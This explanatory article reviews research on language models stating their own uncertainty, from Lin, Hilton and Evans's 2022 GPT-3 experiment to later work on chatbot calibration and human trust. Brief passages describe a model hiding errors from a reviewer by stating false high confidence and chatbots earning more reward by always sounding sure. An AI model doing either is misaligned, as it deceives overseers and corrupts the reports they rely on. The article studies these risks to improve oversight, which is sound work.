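# Stephanie Lin's case for AI that states its own uncertainty, and the research that followed

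## Why would an AI that states its uncertainty be easier to oversee?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write equally fluently whether their answers are right or wrong, so a reader who does not know the subject has little to go on. One proposed remedy is to train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right, as a number ("90% confidence") or in words ("high confidence"). Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They called the result "verbalized probability", or more plainly, stated confidence. They also argued that being able to report its own doubt is one component of a model's honesty, and that honesty helps people keep AI systems in line with what they want.

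Stephanie Lin, the first author, was at the University of Oxford when the paper appeared in May 2022. Lin was also first author, with the same colleagues, of the earlier *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which contains 817 questions written to elicit popular misconceptions from models. Lin later co-authored robustness papers from OpenAI, including *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) and *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). The argument about uncertainty is the joint work of Lin, Hilton and Evans.

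### Calibration and its limits

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. It is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), then gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 15 points and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. Lin and colleagues used a similar measure, the mean absolute deviation (MAD), which puts the same number of answers in every group.

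The Brier score is the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, averaged over all its answers. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

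ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so a model can get a perfect ECE without giving useful confidence estimates. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 answers right and says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its statements to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A second model also gets 60 right, but it says 90% on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. Its ECE is also zero. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.15 for the second.

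Another measure, the AUC, captures only how well a model's confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The model that always says 60% has an AUC of 0.5, and the model that varies its confidence has one of 0.81. Someone deciding which answers to check needs good sorting at least as much as good calibration.

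### Why words

A language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. Most earlier work on calibration used these probabilities, often under the name "logits".

Lin and colleagues objected that the probabilities a model assigns to its sentences measure uncertainty about phrasing. If a model is certain that a vaccine works but has four equally likely ways of saying so, each sentence gets a probability of only 25%. Adding up the probabilities of every paraphrase would fix this for a short claim, but a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list.

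Researchers can get around the problem of phrasing without asking the model to state its uncertainty in words. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so it cannot be paraphrased. For open questions, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". Lin and colleagues tested a version of this method.

The practical reasons are stronger. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) that chatbots do not usually show users token probabilities. A system that uses search engines or other outside tools may have no usable probability for its final output. But any system that writes can state its uncertainty in words, and a user with no technical training can ask "How sure are you about what you just said?" and understand the reply. In slides for a talk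 on their paper, Lin and colleagues add that language can express more than a single probability can. For example, a model could say that inflation will probably be between 2% and 4%, with the lower end more likely.

### From stated confidence to honesty

The case for easier oversight rests on four claims:

1. The model holds some estimate of how reliable its answer is.
2. It can put that estimate into words.
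3. The words report the estimate faithfully.
4. People who read the words act on them.

There is fair evidence that models hold an internal estimate of how likely their answers are to be right. In the tests by Steyvers and colleagues, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The main result of the 2022 experiment was that GPT-3 could learn to put a reasonably calibrated estimate into words. It is harder to establish that a model's stated estimate matches its internal one, which is a question of honesty.

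Lin and colleagues define a model as honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, and will not misrepresent any internal state. A model that never lied but could not express a doubt it represented internally would not meet this definition. Hilton told TechTalks, in *Can GPT-3 be honest when it speaks nonsense?*, that expressing uncertainty is "a crucial aspect of honesty", because a model will always be uncertain about some things.

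"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" links honesty to safety in one sentence: if an honest model has a "misinformed or malign internal state", it can tell people, who can then act accordingly. This nearly follows from the definition of honesty, since an honest model can disclose whatever it represents. It still has to be shown that training a model to attach percentages to its answers moves it towards that kind of honesty. Anyone with an answer key can test a model's stated confidence over many questions, but there is no answer key for a harmful aim, which the model might also have a reason to hide. The reasoning supports the paper's description of stated confidence as "a component" of honesty, but no stronger claim.

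The definition builds on *Truthful AI*, in which Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) separated honesty (saying only what the system believes) from truthfulness (saying only what is true). They counted good calibration as part of truthfulness in a broad sense, and they preferred truthfulness as a public standard because nobody yet knows how to check the beliefs of an arbitrary AI system. The definition also relates to a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge*: how to train a model to report facts it has picked up but that people cannot see, such as that someone has tampered with a camera. A model's chance of being wrong is a small fact of this kind, and it is unusually easy to check.

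Lin and colleagues concede that a model could be calibrated but still dishonest if it imitated a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. For example, a model that had read a good weather forecaster might repeat the forecaster's 70%. The number would be accurate, but it would reflect the forecaster's belief rather than the model's. They argue that this imitation should fail where a model's strengths differ from people's. GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at multiplying small numbers, so copying people's confidence would have made it badly miscalibrated on arithmetic. They conclude that a model calibrated across a diverse set of such questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence.

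This is a good answer to the worry about copying people, but it works less well against a model that has learned how often it gets each type of question wrong and states that rate without drawing on anything about the particular answer. Such a model could also be calibrated on diverse questions. Whether to call it honest depends on whether the learned rate counts as something the model believes about its answer, which the definition leaves open.

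Another difficulty is that calibration can only be measured on questions with known answers, and Lin and colleagues want stated confidence partly for questions with no known answer, such as economic forecasts and open problems in science. Training raises a related problem. Hilton told TechTalks that rewarding a model for accurate confidence requires knowing how likely its claims are to be correct, which gets harder to find out as models grow more capable. People would therefore have to test the model on questions they can check and trust that its calibration carries over to the ones they cannot.

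### What a reviewer gains

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and a reviewer has time to check 20. The model is well calibrated, and it states 95% confidence in 80 of the answers and 50% in the other 20. The reviewer should expect 4 errors among the 80 confident answers and 10 among the 20 doubtful ones. Checking the 20 doubtful answers would catch about 10 of the 14 errors, while checking 20 answers at random would catch about 3.

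If the same model says 95% for every answer, the reviewer has no reason to check one before another and would expect 5 errors when there are 14. If it said 86% for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated and the reviewer would expect the right number of errors, but still wouldn't know which answers to check first.

The example assumes that the reviewer can recognise an error on seeing it, which takes expertise, a reference source or a great deal of time. It also assumes that the model has no reason to hide its errors. To get a wrong answer past the reviewer, a model would only have to state 95% confidence in it, which would place it among the 80 answers that the reviewer skips. Stated uncertainty therefore helps the reviewer catch honest mistakes, but it helps with deliberate ones only if the model reports its confidence faithfully.

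### Do people act on it?

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge a model's reliability from what it writes. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation for every question. Some people saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. All of them estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's token probabilities, which the researchers used to measure its confidence.

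With the models' ordinary explanations, people did little better than guessing:

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's token probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, most of people's mistakes came from trusting the models too much. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at spotting the models' errors.

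In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. For all three models, people's trust rose with each step up in expressed certainty. Longer explanations also made people more trusting, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then simulated models whose wording followed their actual confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two matched. People's estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers chose the wording, the result concerns how people read expressions of doubt and doesn't show whether a model would report its doubts faithfully on its own.

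Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time. A warning helps someone who can look the answer up or pass the question to an expert, and these participants could do neither.

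A larger and more recent study found weaker effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no sign of reliability or with one such as a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or sources. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of sign people had seen no longer mattered, and correctness had a far larger effect than anything else.

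The design probably understates what stated confidence could do. The researchers assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the stated confidence carried no information about accuracy. Participants saw only one screenshot, so they couldn't learn whether to rely on it, and they didn't have to make any decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports another recent experiment, in which people did make decisions with AI advice. They felt surer of those decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it was low (5.5 to 5.7). That effect is useful only if the AI's certainty is deserved.

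Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American users, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways users checked an answer, while looking things up online was among the most common.

Interviews with eight users, all under 30, suggest a further obstacle. They all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confident" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between these readings during the interview. One participant assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but the difference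 matters for oversight. Given 100 answers at a well-calibrated 85%, a user who reads the figure as a probability expects about 15 errors, while one who reads it as assurance that the answers are right expects none.

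## What did the 2022 GPT-3 experiment show?

Lin and colleagues tested on a small scale whether calibration carries over to new kinds of questions. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then measured its calibration on other kinds of arithmetic.

### The questions

Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 arithmetic tasks. A program generates the questions and the correct answers. Each task is divided into question types by the number of digits and the way numbers are written ("1000" or "1,000").

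| Group | Use | Tasks | Question types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Training | 7 | 109 | What is 109 - 3? |
| Multiplication and division | Testing | 8 | 71 | What is the remainder when 515 is divided by 8? |
| Several right answers | Testing | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100 |

GPT-3 did much better on some types of question than on others. It was worse at multiplication than at addition, for example, and worse still when the numbers were long. This variation matters for the test because a model with the same accuracy on everything could look calibrated by stating the same confidence every time. The researchers used the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, for the same reason. Smaller models got so few answers right that they would have been reasonably calibrated if they had stated 0% confidence every time.

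GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions, somewhat lower on multiplication and division, and 65% on questions with several right answers. A model that had only learned to state low confidence would therefore do badly on the questions with several right answers.

### The training

The researchers had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each training type, about 10,000 in all. They used the share it got right in each type as the confidence label for all 100 answers of that type. If GPT-3 got 44 of 100 questions right, every one of those answers was labeled 44%, including the wrong ones.

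They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to produce the label when given the question and its own answer. The answers stayed fixed, so only the stated confidence could improve.

Some labels look odd beside the answers. GPT-3 correctly gave 51 as the number that is 7 less than 58, but the label was 44%. It also correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the label was 19%. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that labels made this way can be poor for individual answers, but judged them good enough for the experiment.

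A second version used five words instead of percentages. Each word covered a fifth of the scale and counted as the midpoint of its range, so the word for 60% to 80% counted as 70%.

Labelling by type also limited how long training was useful. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two questions of the same type right, so both answers have the label 50%. A model that gave 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score, but further training would push it towards 50% for both. The researchers saw signs of this. As training went on, GPT-3 kept getting better at matching the labels, but its Brier score on the training questions levelled off or got worse, so they stopped after about 2,700 examples.

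### Results on new questions

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with two kinds of token probability. The first was the probability GPT-3 assigned to its own answer, which needs no training. The second was the probability it assigned to the word "True" placed after its answer. For the second method, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the same questions, with each answer labelled true or false depending on whether it was right. They also included a constant baseline, which gives every answer the single confidence level that scored best on the training questions.

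The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, and the MAD in percentage points. Lower is better for both. Saying 50% for every answer gives a Brier score of 25, whatever the questions.

| Method | Several answers: Brier | Several answers: MAD | Multiplication and division: Brier | Multiplication and division: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Stated numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
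| Stated words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Token probability of the answer | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Token probability of "True" | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |

On the several-answer questions, stated numbers did best by a wide margin and were the only method to beat always giving 50% confidence. GPT-3 was still underconfident, because it got a much larger share of these questions right than of the questions in its training.

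The constant baseline repeats one number, so its MAD is the gap between that number and GPT-3's actual accuracy. Subtracting the square of that gap from the baseline's Brier score leaves 24.4, which is what someone would score if they knew GPT-3's overall accuracy on these questions and stated it every time. GPT-3's stated numbers did better, at 22.0, despite being miscalibrated, so they must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

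The two token-probability methods were at a disadvantage here. If a question asks for any number smaller than 621, GPT-3 may assign a low probability to 518 because hundreds of other numbers are also correct. The "True" method avoids this problem, but the researchers could not use the same signal to stop its training early. They think it probably did worse because it overfitted the training questions.

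On multiplication and division, where each question has one right answer, the token probabilities did better than stated numbers. The probability of the answer had a Brier score of 10.4 with no training. Stated numbers only matched the constant baseline on the Brier score (15.5 against 15.3), and their MAD was more than twice as high (19.0 against 8.5). The constant baseline benefited from GPT-3's accuracy being close to what it had been in training. Even so, stated numbers should have beaten it, because they vary from answer to answer.

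Lin and colleagues say that stated confidence generalised reasonably well to both test sets, and that words and numbers performed similarly. But confidence stated in numbers scored well on the several-answer questions and poorly on multiplication and division. Confidence stated in words did the opposite, and on the several-answer questions it scored worse than always stating 50% confidence would have.

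### Changing the training

The researchers also trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division and tested it on the other two groups. On addition and subtraction, confidence stated as numbers scored 17.0 and confidence stated in words scored 16.4, where lower is better. Both beat the constant baseline of 20.1, but the probability GPT-3 assigned to the answer's tokens, which required no training, did better still at 15.5.

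On the several-answer questions, stated numbers scored 36.3 and stated words 30.5 (lower is better). Both did better than the other methods, which scored between 37.4 and 43.9, but every method did worse than always giving 50% confidence. Lin and colleagues point out that labels above 50% were rare in this training set, while GPT-3's accuracy was above 50% on most of the several-answer tasks. They also suspect that the fine-tuned model could only produce percentages that had appeared in its training. If so, GPT-3 had learned a set of labels more than a scale, and had no good way to state a confidence higher than those it had seen.

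In another test, the researchers put up to 50 labelled examples from the addition and subtraction set into the prompt instead of fine-tuning GPT-3, choosing new examples for each test question. GPT-3 was poorly calibrated with a few examples, began to improve at about 25, and was close to the fine-tuned model at 50. The researchers averaged GPT-3's five most likely outputs, weighted by their token probabilities, rather than taking the percentage it would have written, so this method was not purely verbal.

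Lin and colleagues note that the writer Gwern Branwen had already shown in 2020 that GPT-3 could express uncertainty about simple trivia when given instructions and a few examples. Branwen's examples and test questions were of the same kind, whereas CalibratedMath tests a model on questions unlike those it learned from. In their May 2022 preprint, Lin and colleagues described their result as, to their knowledge, the first time a model had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. They left this claim out of the abstract when they published the paper later that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

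### Was GPT-3 reporting its own uncertainty?

Lin and colleagues argue that the training taught GPT-3 to express uncertainty it already had. If so, its statements would be honest in the researchers' sense, because they would put an internal state into words. Alternatively, GPT-3 may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which an outside observer could learn from its test results.

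There is evidence that GPT-3 was not just converting its token probabilities into words. The researchers compared how well its stated confidence and its token probabilities scored on each type of multiplication and division question, and found only a moderate correlation between the two sets of scores. That rules out simple copying, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 was drawing on better information. Its token probabilities predicted its errors on these questions more accurately than its stated confidence did. If its stated confidence had reflected everything GPT-3 represented about its own reliability, it should have predicted those errors at least as well.

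The researchers also checked whether simple rules, such as "the more digits, the lower the confidence", could explain the results. They trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical model, on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether an answer is right from GPT-3's embedding of the question and answer (a list of numbers representing the text).

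| Method | Several answers: Brier | Several answers: MAD | Multiplication and division: Brier | Multiplication and division: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Regression on surface features | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

The paper labels the first row only "verbalized probability", but the figures in that row are for the words version. Stated words clearly beat the regression on multiplication and division but only barely on the several-answer questions (29.0 against 29.7), where all three methods were worse than a flat 50%. Stated numbers beat the regression easily on the several-answer questions (22.0 against 29.7) but only narrowly on multiplication and division (15.5 against 17.7).

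Stated confidence therefore had the better Brier score in all four comparisons, which is good evidence against these particular rules. But the regression was a weak baseline. One of its three features was the operation, and nothing in its training could have taught it how hard division or finding a prime number is for GPT-3. GPT-3 could have learned which arithmetic problems are hard from its large amount of training text, without learning anything about its own abilities. In their slides, Lin and colleagues appropriately limit their claim, ruling out simple rules only "for heuristics we tested".

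The linear probe was meant to show that GPT-3 had the relevant information before the confidence training. It did better than the constant baseline on multiplication and division (14.0 against 15.3), so the embeddings contained something useful. However, they came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to judge whether texts have similar meanings. Lin and colleagues expected similar results from the original model but did not test it. The probe also cannot show whether GPT-3 used this information when it stated its confidence, or whether the information concerned its own chance of being right or just the difficulty of the question.

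The prompt with 50 examples is probably the experiment's best evidence that GPT-3 was using something it already had. Fifty examples cannot cover even half of the 109 training types, and none came from the test groups, so it is hard to see how GPT-3 could have learned from them what makes a question difficult. It might already have had a general sense of difficulty, and the examples might only have shown it how to turn that into a percentage. The slides' only comment on this question is "Maybe — there is evidence for this".

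### What the labels taught

The training labels make it harder to credit GPT-3 with self-knowledge, because a model that learned them perfectly would only be stating its success rate on each type of question. In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues later criticised earlier training methods for relying on "inaccurate group-level confidence estimates", and the CalibratedMath labels are group-level estimates.

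There is a small sign that GPT-3's confidence reflected more than the labels it was trained on. During training, its Brier score stopped improving even as it got better at matching the labels. One explanation is that its confidence had been somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones of the same type, and that further training was removing the difference. Comparing its confidence in right and wrong answers within each type would test this directly, but Lin and colleagues did not report that comparison.

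For the five words GPT-3 would use to state its confidence, the researchers first tried an ordered set from "lowest" to "highest". They got very slightly better results with arbitrary names, "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", and used those throughout. People don't use these names to express confidence, so GPT-3 could not have been copying human usage, which supports the claim that it was not imitating human expressions of doubt. But the names also made the words version a five-way classification task, so it shows little about whether GPT-3 could use ordinary words such as "likely" accurately.

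### How well can an outsider do?

An earlier experiment shows how much someone can predict about a model's errors without looking inside it. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) studied BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot. BlenderBot got about 5% of trivia questions right, and only 14% of its confident answers were correct.

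A separately trained predictor estimated from the chatbot's internal states how likely each answer was to be right. A modified chatbot then reworded the answer to sound confident or doubtful, to match the estimate. The share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, mainly because the system hedged far more often. It gave 72 confident answers out of 3,793, down from 1,062. The wording was better calibrated, but the confidence estimate came from the predictor rather than from the chatbot itself.

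Mielke and colleagues then varied the predictor's input. BERT, a separate language model given only the text, predicted the chatbot's errors about as well as the predictor with access to the chatbot's internal states, with average log losses of 0.1635 and 0.1650 respectively (lower is better). A version given only the chatbot's internal representation of the question, and not the answer, was slightly worse at 0.1802. Some kinds of question, such as those beginning with "who" or "which", were harder for the chatbot, and an outside model could learn that pattern.

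BlenderBot was a much weaker model than GPT-3, and got so few answers right that low confidence was nearly always correct. Even so, the GPT-3 experiment needed a comparison like the one with BERT. If GPT-3 had predicted its own errors better than another capable model trained on the same questions, answers and labels, we would have a stronger reason to think it was using knowledge about itself. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which reports similar experiments, also notes in a footnote that a model may be learning how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether it knows the answer itself.

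Researchers have since looked inside other models for the source of their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises recent findings that some models compute a confidence estimate while answering, store it, and retrieve it when asked, and that this estimate contains information missing from their token probabilities. The 2022 experiment could not establish anything this close to self-report. But the paper also cites evidence that a model's internal signal for how likely its answer is to be right is separate from its signal for the confidence it states.

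### Limits of the experiment

Lin and colleagues tested one model, GPT-3, on one subject, arithmetic. They say that GPT-3's accuracy differed greatly between the training and test sets, but the content and format of the questions did not change much. Naming a prime number and adding two numbers are different tasks, but both are short arithmetic questions with answers that a program can check. They suggested testing other subjects, such as history and biology, and other formats, such as conversation, long answers and forecasts. In their slides, they also proposed studying whether models use their uncertainty when making decisions, as well as when reporting beliefs.

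The researchers also regarded their training method as a compromise. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, would have been more principled if the reward came from a proper scoring rule. Such a model would earn more reward by stating higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, even on questions of the same type. The researchers chose supervised training on fixed labels because it was easier with OpenAI's tools. Hilton told TechTalks that the "True" method did use a proper scoring rule, since its training scored each answer against whether it was right. That method did better than stated confidence on multiplication and division but worse on the several-answer questions, so a better training objective alone did not make calibration carry over.

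## Are chatbots trained on human feedback overconfident, and does asking them help?

The GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned had learned mainly by predicting text. Chatbots go through further training, which usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this training could make a chatbot's confidence less accurate.

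### Self-knowledge before and after human feedback

In July 2022, two months after Lin and colleagues released their preprint, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used two measures of what a model knows about its own reliability:

- P(True) is the probability that a given answer is right, read from the token "True" as in the GPT-3 experiment.
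- P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will get a question right, estimated before it proposes an answer.

P(True) needed no extra training, but it was well calibrated only when the prompt included several examples. For P(IK), the researchers had the model answer each training question 30 times, then trained an extra numerical output to predict the share of correct answers. They also tried having the model write this estimate as a percentage, much as Lin and colleagues had done, but stopped when early experiments showed no major gains.

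After the largest model was trained only on trivia, its P(IK) separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. The model was often poorly calibrated on new tasks and was mostly underconfident, as GPT-3 had been on the questions with several answers.

The researchers also compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text, which the GPT-3 experiment had not done. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so P(IK) partly reflected something specific to the model as well as how hard a question is in general.

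Most of this work used models without RLHF. In a quick test, models with RLHF had very poorly calibrated token probabilities, but changing the temperature setting largely fixed them on three sets of questions. Temperature flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities. At the researchers' setting of 2.5, a 95% to 5% split between two options becomes about 76% to 24%. Since such a simple correction worked, RLHF had probably exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. The researchers warned that heavier training might do damage that temperature could not repair. The correction also requires token probabilities, which chatbot users rarely see.

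### Asking for a probability

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chatbots directly for their confidence. They took the idea of verbalized confidence from Lin and colleagues but dropped the fine-tuning. In their basic prompt, they asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct.

They tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all of Lin's TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. Many of the models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question 10 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared.

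The table gives the ECE, where 0.140 means 14 percentage points. "Four guesses" means the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable one.

| Model | TriviaQA: sampling | TriviaQA: one guess | TriviaQA: four guesses | SciQ: sampling | SciQ: one guess | SciQ: four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
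| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking ChatGPT for a probability halved its ECE on trivia but did little on the science questions until the model also had to consider alternative answers. Tian and colleagues borrowed that extra step from psychology, where people become less overconfident after thinking about how they might be wrong. On TruthfulQA, asking for four guesses cut ChatGPT's ECE from 0.451 to 0.203, which is still a large error.

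Asking helped mostly by reducing general overconfidence. Tian and colleagues also reported Brier scores after a temperature adjustment, which removes much of that overconfidence from both methods. On that measure, asking ChatGPT for one guess and a probability was only slightly better than sampling, scoring 0.138 against 0.142 on TriviaQA and 0.214 against 0.223 on SciQ.

For the other four models, asking made this score worse on TriviaQA. The change was small for GPT-4 and Claude 2, but Claude 1's score rose from 0.117 to 0.160, and Llama 2's rose from 0.156 to 0.186 even though its ECE fell by half. On SciQ, only Claude 1's score got worse. Some of the difference may come from the answers themselves, because taking the most common of 10 answers can improve accuracy. Even so, a lower ECE did not guarantee that the stated numbers were more useful.

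How the researchers asked also mattered. When ChatGPT gave its answer first and its probability in a second message, its ECE was almost as high as with sampling on TriviaQA (0.131) and higher than with sampling on SciQ (0.340). If ChatGPT were directly reporting a settled internal estimate, the timing of the question should matter much less.

Tian and colleagues also had the models choose from phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely". When they converted the phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.148 on SciQ. When they instead assigned each phrase the model's accuracy on other questions where it had used that phrase, the ECE dropped to 0.028. GPT-4 was using the phrases consistently, but a reader who took them in their ordinary sense would have been misled.

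### Why stated confidence is too high

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, credit Lin and colleagues with introducing verbalized confidence but note that that team had not studied asking models for it without training. Xiong and colleagues tested this with five models on eight sets of questions, mostly reasoning problems. The average ECE was 0.180 for GPT-4 and 0.377 for GPT-3.5. Most stated confidence fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. It was a poor guide to which answers were right, with an average AUC of 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-3.5, where 0.5 is chance.

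This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' results. They showed that a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than an estimate from repeated sampling, mainly on questions of factual recall. Stated confidence can still be much too high, especially on harder questions.

A low ECE can also hide the problem. When GPT-4 worked through grade-school maths problems step by step, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence was no help in finding the mistakes.

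Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. Lin and colleagues had also worried about imitation, but their training tied the stated numbers to GPT-3's own success rates, which a prompt alone does not do.

The agreement among GPT-3.5's answers was a better guide to whether it was right than its stated confidence. When Xiong and colleagues had it answer each maths problem five times and used the agreement among its answers as its confidence, the AUC was 0.93. Its stated confidence, with the same step-by-step prompt, had an AUC of 0.55, which means it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

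Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that the reward models used for RLHF are one cause of overconfidence in chatbots. They used a standard test set of paired responses, one preferred and one rejected. They made two copies of the same response, added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other, and had reward models score both. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence, whether the response was preferred or rejected. A chatbot trained on those rewards can therefore earn more by always stating high confidence.

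Their training experiments support this explanation, although less simply than the paper suggests. Ordinary RLHF lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE in nine of 12 comparisons (six sets of questions, each with two kinds of prompt), partly because accuracy improved, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. The prompts in that training never asked for a confidence score, so the reward models' bias had little opportunity to affect the results. When the researchers added such requests to some of the prompts and kept the same reward model, the ECE was higher than before RLHF in nine of the 12.

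They tested two repairs, both named after PPO, the algorithm they used for RLHF. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C keeps the reward model but changes how the reward is calculated. It removes the stated confidence, scores the response without it, and then adjusts that score:

reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *a*)(*s* − 0.5)

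Here *r* is the score for the response alone, *a* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward if the response scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without showing its working:

| Training | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: accuracy |
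|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.093 | 87% | 0.208 | 72% | 0.461 | 41% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.068 | 91% | 0.173 | 76% | 0.425 | 47% |
| RLHF with confidence requests | 0.096 | 90% | 0.222 | 77% | 0.548 | 44% |
| PPO-M | 0.027 | 90% | 0.121 | 77% | 0.399 | 47% |
| PPO-C | 0.032 | 91% | 0.046 | 77% | 0.349 | 45% |

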